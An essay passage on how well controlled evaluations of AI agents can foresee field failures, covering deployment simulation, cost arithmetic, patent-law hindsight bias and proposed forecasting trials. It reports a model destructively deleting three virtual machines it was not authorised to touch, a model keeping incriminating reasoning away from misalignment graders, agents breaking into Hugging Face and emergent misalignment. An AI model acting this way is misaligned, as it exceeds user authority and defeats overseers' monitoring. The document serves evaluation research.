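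The company simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's use in both ChatGPT conversations and coding sessions. In the ChatGPT conversations, it found no calculator hacking and no new type of misbehaviour. In the coding sessions, the simulation predicted that severe actions, meaning those a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, would be more frequent than with GPT-5.5. When the company monitored its internal use of the model, it found an increase of similar size. In one real session, a user had authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, chose three others without asking, and ran a destructive cleanup on those.

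This is the best sign so far that the method can work for agents, but it is not a pure forecast. Some of the replayed sessions came from employees using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was already in use at OpenAI when the company ran the simulation. These simulations were also somewhat easier for the judge to detect, and it mistook them for real sessions 42 percent of the time.

A later result is harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI takes this as one sign of better alignment, and other tests in the card support this. But the card also reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI's graders for misalignment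 rely on that reasoning, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour they no longer recognise.

### Where earlier conversations run out

OpenAI says its experiments were limited to behaviours that occur at least about once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a replay of a million. OpenAI therefore recommends deployment simulation as a supplement to adversarial testing, which can target rare and dangerous cases.

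The method also tests one reply at a time. OpenAI says that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve its estimates in early experiments. That may hold for chat, but many agent failures build up over hours. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent, for example, came to claim over two days that it had a body. In a replay, the older model has written everything up to the last step, so a candidate that tends to go wrong gradually starts each test from a history in which the older model behaved sensibly.

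Replaying earlier sessions, with a model simulating the sandbox, would sometimes help. Earlier OpenAI models had given up on submitting the speedrun result to GitHub, and a replay from that point would have been a good way to see whether a more persistent model carried on. But the model simulating the sandbox would have had to decide whether an escape attempt succeeded without information about a real security hole that nobody had found yet.

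Most importantly, deployment simulation needs a record of earlier use. Its scenarios come from the field, so it is only a partial example for critics who say a controlled evaluation could have replaced a field experiment. The same is true when the scenarios come from WildChat, which is also a record of real people using real models. Once such a record exists, a developer can test each new model against it without exposing anyone to the result. Nobody had a comparable record for an AI shopkeeper in early 2025 or for a group of agents with their own email accounts, so the first people to run them had to produce it.

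## How to test the objection fairly

The cost of searching for a failure includes all the tests that find nothing, which the price of the finished test leaves out. The difference can be calculated. The failure rates and prices below are invented unless a source is named.

### The price of not knowing

Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of runs of one scenario. The chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* runs is 0.98 to the power *n*, which first drops below 5 percent at 149 runs. A tester who knows the scenario and wants a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once therefore needs 149 runs, which would cost $745 at $5 a run.

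Suppose the tester has a list of 200 equally plausible scenarios. Giving each one 149 runs costs $149,000. If the tester takes them in random order and stops at the first failure, the search covers about half the list on average and costs about $75,000, a hundred times the price of the known test. It is somewhat cheaper to run every scenario once per round and repeat the rounds until one fails. Each round costs $1,000, and a 2 percent failure takes 50 rounds to appear on average, so this search costs about $50,000.

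These figures hold only if the right scenario is on the list. If the chance of that is only 60 percent, a tester who spends the full $149,000 has a 57 percent chance of finding the failure. Summer Yue did not have inbox size on her list when she tried out her email agent.

The tester also has to recognise the failure. If the scoring detects it only half the time, the known test needs 299 runs instead of 149, and if the scoring never detects it, no number of runs is enough.

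In the critic's favour, few testers would consider all 200 scenarios equally plausible. If the right one is among the ten that a good tester would try first, finding it costs at most $7,450. Much of the disagreement about foresight is therefore over how well testers can rank scenarios before running them, and researchers can measure that.

### One test for many scenarios

The critic's case is strongest when a single test covers many scenarios at once. An agent that takes an app to the App Store might go wrong in dozens of places, and testers don't have to choose among them beforehand. If ten such jobs cover all 200 scenarios and a run still costs $5, the search costs $7,450. Longer runs usually cost more, and at $50 each most of the saving disappears.

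| Search | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Known scenario | 149 | $745 |
| 200 scenarios, all covered | 29,800 | $149,000 |
| 200 scenarios, random order, average | about 15,000 | about $75,000 |
| 200 scenarios, one run of each in turn, average | about 10,000 | about $50,000 |
| Ten broad jobs at $5 a run | 1,490 | $7,450 |
| Ten broad jobs at $50 a run | 1,490 | $74,500 |

The cost of repeating a test varies widely by task. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $1,000 on the App Store experiment, but 97.5 percent of that went on checking whether Apple had finished its review, and the development work used only $25 of tokens. A sandbox copy with no waiting could have been run 149 times for less than $4,000, so money alone would not have prevented anyone from finding the phone number. Claude agents wrote a C compiler for about $20,000, and 149 attempts at that would cost nearly $3 million.

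Broad tests also move work from designing scenarios to reading logs. The ten jobs produce 1,490 logs. If an automated reviewer flags a tenth of them and a person spends 20 minutes on each, the reading takes about 50 hours, which is manageable. But this works only if the reviewer flags the right logs, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that the records of long runs can reach hundreds of millions of tokens and that one pass through them is not guaranteed to find everything important.

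OpenAI's replays of old conversations are the broadest test of this kind so far. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) write that the method largely turns coverage into "a sample-size problem" and "an auditing problem". For very rare failures, they propose sampling more heavily from conversations where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate. If nearly all cases of a failure arise in 1% of conversations, a tester who samples only from that 1% needs about a hundredth as many replays. But the tester has to know which conversations are risky, and that again takes some foresight.

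A broad test also covers only what its environment contains. A hundred thousand runs of the first Vending-Bench would not have shown an agent giving a discount to a customer who asked for one, because the simulated customers could not ask.

### How patent law handles the same question

Patent examiners and judges have long had to decide whether something was obvious before anyone had done it. Under the US Patent Act, an invention cannot be patented if it would have been obvious, before the filing date, to a person of ordinary skill in the field. Examiners and judges sometimes make this decision long after that date, and they have to imagine that they have not seen the invention. Karshtedt (2021), in *Nonobviousness*, describes hindsight bias as a danger of judging so late.

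Some of patent law's rules would improve arguments about AI agents. Only prior art counts, meaning what was already known at the relevant date. A critic who followed this rule could cite the January 2026 version of OpenClaw's security page against the Northeastern experiment, but not the version from late February. Courts also consider whether others had tried and failed to solve the same problem. The equivalent for an agent is a tester who searched hard for the kind of failure at issue and did not find it. The CRUX team's two rehearsals would count for little by that standard, because the team was looking for faults in the scaffold.

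According to Mandel's *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016), a challenger may combine several earlier sources only when there was a "reason to combine" them. This rule suits the Northeastern study, which combined known weaknesses in a new way. A critic who calls the combined result obvious would need to show that a tester in January 2026 had a reason to put a persistent stranger and a mailbox without a delete function in the same test.

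The courts have also argued over inventions that were "obvious to try". They once held that such an invention was obvious only if a skilled person would also have expected it to work, but in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that being obvious to try could be enough. The critic of agent tests would like the later rule, which is reasonable when there are only a few things to try. But a tester with 200 scenarios can describe every one as obvious to try and still be unable to run them all.

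Gregory Mandel, a legal scholar, tested how well people make these judgments. He gave mock jurors the background to a real patent dispute, including the prior art and the problem the inventor faced. As in Fischhoff's experiment, some participants also read one extra sentence, which here described the invention. For a baseball training product, 34 percent of those who had not read the sentence thought the solution would have been obvious, compared with 71 percent of those who had. For a fishing lure, the figures were 23 and 54 percent. In both cases, more than half of the jurors who read the sentence and called the invention obvious would apparently not have done so without it.

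These effects look much larger than the ten or so percentage points that Fischhoff found, but the results are hard to compare. Mandel's jurors gave a yes or no answer, so a small change in confidence could reverse it. He also picked inventions whose obviousness was open to dispute, where people are easiest to sway, but those are the kind of cases that critics and developers argue about.

*Patently Non-Obvious* (Mandel, 2006) reports that neither instructions warning jurors about hindsight nor the courts' own tests for obviousness made a difference. *Patently Non-Obvious II* (Mandel, 2007) recommends having people judge what was obvious before they learn what the inventor did. A fair test of the objection would likewise have people judge what controlled tests would catch before they learn how the agent failed in the field.

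Patent law is less helpful on what counts as obvious. Neither Congress nor the courts have defined the term, and Mandel found that similar decision-makers disagreed strikingly often. Technical training did not seem to help them judge what an ordinary specialist would have known, though it may have slightly reduced hindsight bias. A test of the objection should therefore count what people come up with when they don't know the answer, rather than ask experts whether the failure was obvious.

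### A test on past failures

Researchers could test the objection on failures that have already happened, using people or models that have not heard of them. The test would work as follows:

1. The organisers fix a cut-off date, such as the end of 2025, and collect agent failures first reported in the following year.
2. They give test designers only what was public at the cut-off, together with a short description of each planned deployment.
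3. Each design team gets the same budget of money and hours. It submits the tests it would run and names the behaviour that each test looks for.
4. The organisers mix the real failures with decoys, which are equally plausible failures that did not occur.
5. Judges who do not know which failures are real decide which ones the proposed tests match. They follow a rule that the organisers wrote before seeing any proposals.
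6. The organisers also count false alarms, the proposed tests that match no real failure.

The description of the deployment should contain only what the person setting up the agent would have thought worth mentioning. Mentioning that Yue's inbox was very large, for example, would give the designers the answer. Someone who has not heard of the failure should write the description from records made at the time.

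Without a strict matching rule, a proposal such as "test whether the agent exceeds its authority" would match many of the failures in this field. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of language models with hidden flaws that researchers planted for auditing programs to find, has a good example of such a rule. It instructs its automated judge that "vague or general observations are not sufficient" and that a guess must capture the core of the behaviour. A rule for agents might require the proposed test to include the circumstance that triggered the failure and a scorer that would have recorded the failure. The auditors in one of the *AuditBench* tests were told that there was a planted flaw to find, an advantage that ordinary testers lack.

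Good decoys are hard to write. People who know the real failures tend to make the false ones too dull or too strange. Old warnings that never came true could serve as decoys, but somebody thought of each of them in advance, so designers would match them more easily than real surprises. One solution is to have people who know the deployment but not its failures write many candidates, then drop any that a separate group can pick out as fake.

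A failure that nobody reported may still have happened unnoticed, so the organisers would do best to use experiments with public logs, such as the AI Village or the Northeastern study, where they can check for unreported failures.

The judges must not recognise the real failures. This rules out most people who followed AI news in 2026, because they are likely to have heard of cases such as the deleted inbox. Changing the names and details would help. The organisers could also ask the judges afterwards to guess which failures were real. If the judges guess well, the organisers should not trust their scores.

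### Reading the result

Suppose the designers' tests match 12 of 40 real failures (30 percent) and 8 of 40 decoys, which are failures that never happened (20 percent). Much of the tests' success may then come from covering many possible failures. Critics who cited only the 30 percent as the share that testers without hindsight would have caught could be overstating their case.

The difference is 10 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that chance introduces, is

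√(0.3 × 0.7 / 40 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 40) ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 points. The difference is therefore only about one standard error, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from 9 points in the decoys' favour to 29 points in favour of the real failures. This result would settle nothing. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of this size, the organisers would need about 290 real failures and as many decoys. If the designers matched 24 of the 40 real failures and still only 8 decoys, the difference would be four standard errors, and it would be hard to deny that they had foreseen something.

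A critic may object that matching a decoy is not a mistake. A tester who checks for a plausible failure and finds nothing has done the job properly, and the tests would still have caught the 12 real failures. This is right, provided the designers stayed within a realistic budget. The raw match rate estimates how much testers would have caught, while the comparison with decoys shows whether they knew which failures were more likely. If the rates for real failures and decoys are equal, testers caught the real failures only because they tested broadly, and they would need to run more tests to catch more.

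The cost of that coverage depends on the number of false alarms. A team that proposes 60 tests at $745 each and matches 12 failures spends about $3,700 per failure, five times what a tester with hindsight would pay. That would still be cheap compared with most of the damage in this field. If the team needed 2,000 tests to match the same 12 failures, it would spend about $124,000 per failure.

A test aimed at the right behaviour can still miss it, as the first attempts to impersonate an agent's owner at Northeastern did. Where the old model is still available, the organisers should therefore run the matched tests on it before counting a match on paper as a detection.

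### Models as test designers

People who haven't heard of well-known AI failures are usually not good at testing AI agents, and experts are expensive. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), researchers recruited 25 specialists to predict which of two research ideas would work better. The human baseline covered just 45 pairs, and each pair took five specialists a combined total of more than 45 minutes.

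Language models offer a way around this. A model's training data stops at a date called its knowledge cut-off, so the training data of a model with a cut-off in mid-2025 should contain nothing about the deleted inbox. Researchers can also have the model design tests for the same deployment a thousand times, starting fresh each time, which no human expert can do. They can then count how often it proposes a particular test.

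However, later knowledge can still reach the model. The organisers have to turn off web search. A prompt written by someone who knows the answer may hint at it, and the stated cut-off may be unreliable if developers added newer material in later training. Developers already face a version of this problem, since published evaluations can contaminate the training data of new models, as Anthropic notes.

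Leakage is especially hard to detect because it looks like foresight. A model that has read about the real failures will match those and ignore the decoys, so the decoys cannot expose the leakage. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a more direct check, which is to give the model only a paper's title and authors and ask for as much detail as it can recall. The organisers could run the same check on each incident. They could also include failures from shortly before the cut-off. If the model matches most of those but few of the later ones, memory explains the earlier matches and the later matches are probably real predictions.

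Even without leakage, an old model may fail to predict something because it lacks skill rather than information. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, measured a related skill in five recent models. They collected 288 proposed changes to machine-learning programs and asked each model how much each change would raise or lower the program's score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82 percent of the time. *R*², which would be 1 if predictions and outcomes lay exactly on a line, was 0.49 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.13 for Kimi K3. The models with the earliest cut-offs, which are the least likely to know about a failure, are also likely to be the weakest designers.

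Predictions with an *R*² of 0.49 would help decide which of 200 scenarios to run first. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the change Claude Opus 5.5 ranked highest would achieve about 70 percent of the best change's gain. But all five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, the best model predicted about 1.2 and the worst about 0.5. If models underestimate agents' misbehaviour in the same way, they will tend to give low priority to the scenarios with the worst outcomes. These results concern training scores, though, and may not apply to agents' behaviour. Skill varied even within this study, with GPT-6 Astra's *R*² at 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

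### Automated auditors

Some developers already use models to search for misbehaviour. In Anthropic's *Petri*, an open-source tool released in October 2025, one model plays the users and tools that the tested model interacts with, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic first tried it on 14 models with 111 starting instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight, whistleblowing, and cooperation with misuse. *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and measures to make the tests harder for models to recognise.

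Petri improvises within each conversation, but people supply the starting points. Anthropic explains that researchers write instructions "describing what they want to investigate", and *ANCHOR* (2026), which presents a rival tool, likewise describes Petri as testing hypotheses that researchers specify. A tester who never thinks of unsolicited thank-you notes is unlikely to write an instruction about them, though an instruction about outreach in general might lead Petri to them.

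Models can write the instructions too. *AlphaPetri* reports a small pilot in which machine-written instructions did as well as human-written ones on a low budget. The paper is a proposal for a larger, preregistered trial that still needs partners, so the pilot is only weak evidence that this step can be automated.

An auditor's performance may also depend on its resources. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor different resources, such as access to the codebase, and found that this could change how much misbehaviour it drew out of coding agents. The organisers of a backward-looking test would have to decide what a tester would have had at the time, since extra documents could make a failure look easier to find than it was.

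The clearest evidence on the difference between reproducing a failure and finding one comes from the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Researchers reproduced the behaviour afterwards for *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), but they write that "we succeeded only because we knew what we were looking for", and that the work was still very labour-intensive. Standard alignment tests did not measure most of the behaviours involved. The researchers then built an automated method for producing a behaviour from a general description of it. This makes reproduction easier, but someone must still supply the description.

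The same trial that would test human designers could also test these tools. One auditor would get only the deployment's description, while another would get instructions from experts. Both would have the same budget and face the same decoys. If the auditor without expert instructions did nearly as well, the critic would have a strong argument that not knowing the scenario no longer matters much.

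### Asking people before they know

A much easier method is to describe an experiment to researchers before its results are public and ask what they expect. Betley and colleagues did this before they reported emergent misalignment in 2025. They had trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without telling the user, and the model then gave malicious advice and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) says they discovered this by accident.

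Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* that the team ran "a little survey" without revealing the result, and people did not expect it. He also knew of no theory that had predicted it. The survey is modest evidence because it was small and the team had a surprising result to report, but it is much better than asking people after they know the result. A larger survey could include invented results as decoys to identify people who dismiss every strange outcome and so would have dismissed this one too.

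The result soon became easier to produce once it was public. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes small models that gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent before, and reports the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. Someone who learned about the effect from this later work could easily conclude that any student with a graphics card would have found it.

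Emergent misalignment also counts against the view that only the real world produces surprises, because it was found in a controlled experiment. The result suggested what to test for, but knowing about it did not ensure that developers looked. Evans described models that Anthropic used internally and had trained to answer every request, however harmful. In 2026, after the lab result had been published, researchers found that these models had some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended or known about. Evans thinks that training a model to help with bad activities probably gave it a somewhat bad disposition in general.

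The best-known study of how well experts foresee results comes from economics. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics to forecast how hard online workers would work under 15 incentive schemes, including pay, charity and gifts. They had publicly registered the plan for this comparison as *Expert Forecasts of Real-Effort Experiment*. The experts' average forecast was close to the actual results and more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts.

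This gives critics some support, since experts as a group predicted an experiment's results quite well. It doesn't support a lone critic who claims to have known all along, because almost every individual's forecast was less accurate than the average forecast. Citations, academic rank and field did not predict who would be accurate. Experts as a group predicted the size of the effects better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the 15 arrangements, and a tester with a long list of scenarios mainly needs the ranking.

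The economists gave their forecasters a list of 15 arrangements. Someone testing an agent has to come up with the list of possible failures, and the study doesn't show that experts would be good at that. A forecasting survey about an agent should therefore have two stages. People first propose failures without seeing anyone else's ideas, and then a larger group estimates how likely each one is.

### What a list of field failures leaves out

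Any test that starts from field failures underestimates controlled evaluations, because a fault that a developer catches in the lab and fixes never becomes a field failure. Suppose an agent has 100 faults. The lab catches 90 and the developer fixes 89 of those, so 11 faults reach the public, only one of which the lab had caught. Someone who studied only those 11 would conclude that the lab catches about 9 percent of faults, when the true figure is 90 percent.

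Patent appeals show the same effect. Mandel points out that applicants appeal only when they lose, so applications that deserved to fail make up a growing share of the later stages. The success rate on appeal is therefore weak evidence of how good most applications are.

Some selection effects work the other way. Developers may count lab failures that would never have occurred in real use, which makes the lab's record look better than it is. A field failure also enters the list only if someone notices it. For example, the false phone number is on the list only because the CRUX team read its logs.

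For the backward-looking test, this means adding failures that developers found and fixed before release, which they sometimes describe in system cards, and deployments in which nothing went wrong. If every deployment on the list ended badly, designers who know this have information that testers lacked at the time. The sample will still miss failures that developers fixed without telling anyone.

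### A test on the next agent

A test that begins before anyone has seen the agent fail avoids most of these problems. A developer would give two teams the same new agent, with the same model, scaffold and standing instructions. One team would use only controlled evaluations. The other would run the agent among real people who had agreed to take part. The organisers would assign testers to the teams at random, so that neither team got all the good ones, and give both the same budget. The developer would fix nothing until the test ended, except where someone was at risk.

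Before starting, both teams would register the failures they expected and how likely they thought each one was. Outside forecasters, including any willing critics, would do the same. The teams would then work without contacting each other. Afterwards, people who did not know which team had reported each failure would combine the two lists and decide which entries described the same failure.

Suppose the lab team finds 20 kinds of failure and the field team finds 15, with 6 in common. The lab then caught 6 of the 15 field failures, or 40 percent. This is a direct estimate of how often the objection is right. With so few failures, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 16 to 68 percent, so the organisers would have to repeat the exercise with several agents.

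The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals in one catch, then counting how many in a second catch have marks. If the two teams' searches were independent, the same method gives a total of 20 × 15 / 6, or 50 kinds of failure, 21 of which neither team found. The real total is probably higher, because some failures are easy for anyone to find and therefore appear on both lists.

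The lab team would then read about the nine failures that only the field team had found and try to reproduce them. If it reproduced eight, then 14 of the 15 field failures would be reproducible in a lab, even though the same team with the same budget had found only six of them beforehand. The developer could also run its ordinary release tests on the agent before the two teams began, to see how many of the 15 it would have caught in practice.

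A lab team that knows it is in a contest will probably search harder than most developers before a release, so its result would be a generous estimate of what controlled tests catch. The field team's participants would also know they were in an experiment and might behave better than ordinary customers, or much worse, as Anthropic's employees did with the shopkeeper.
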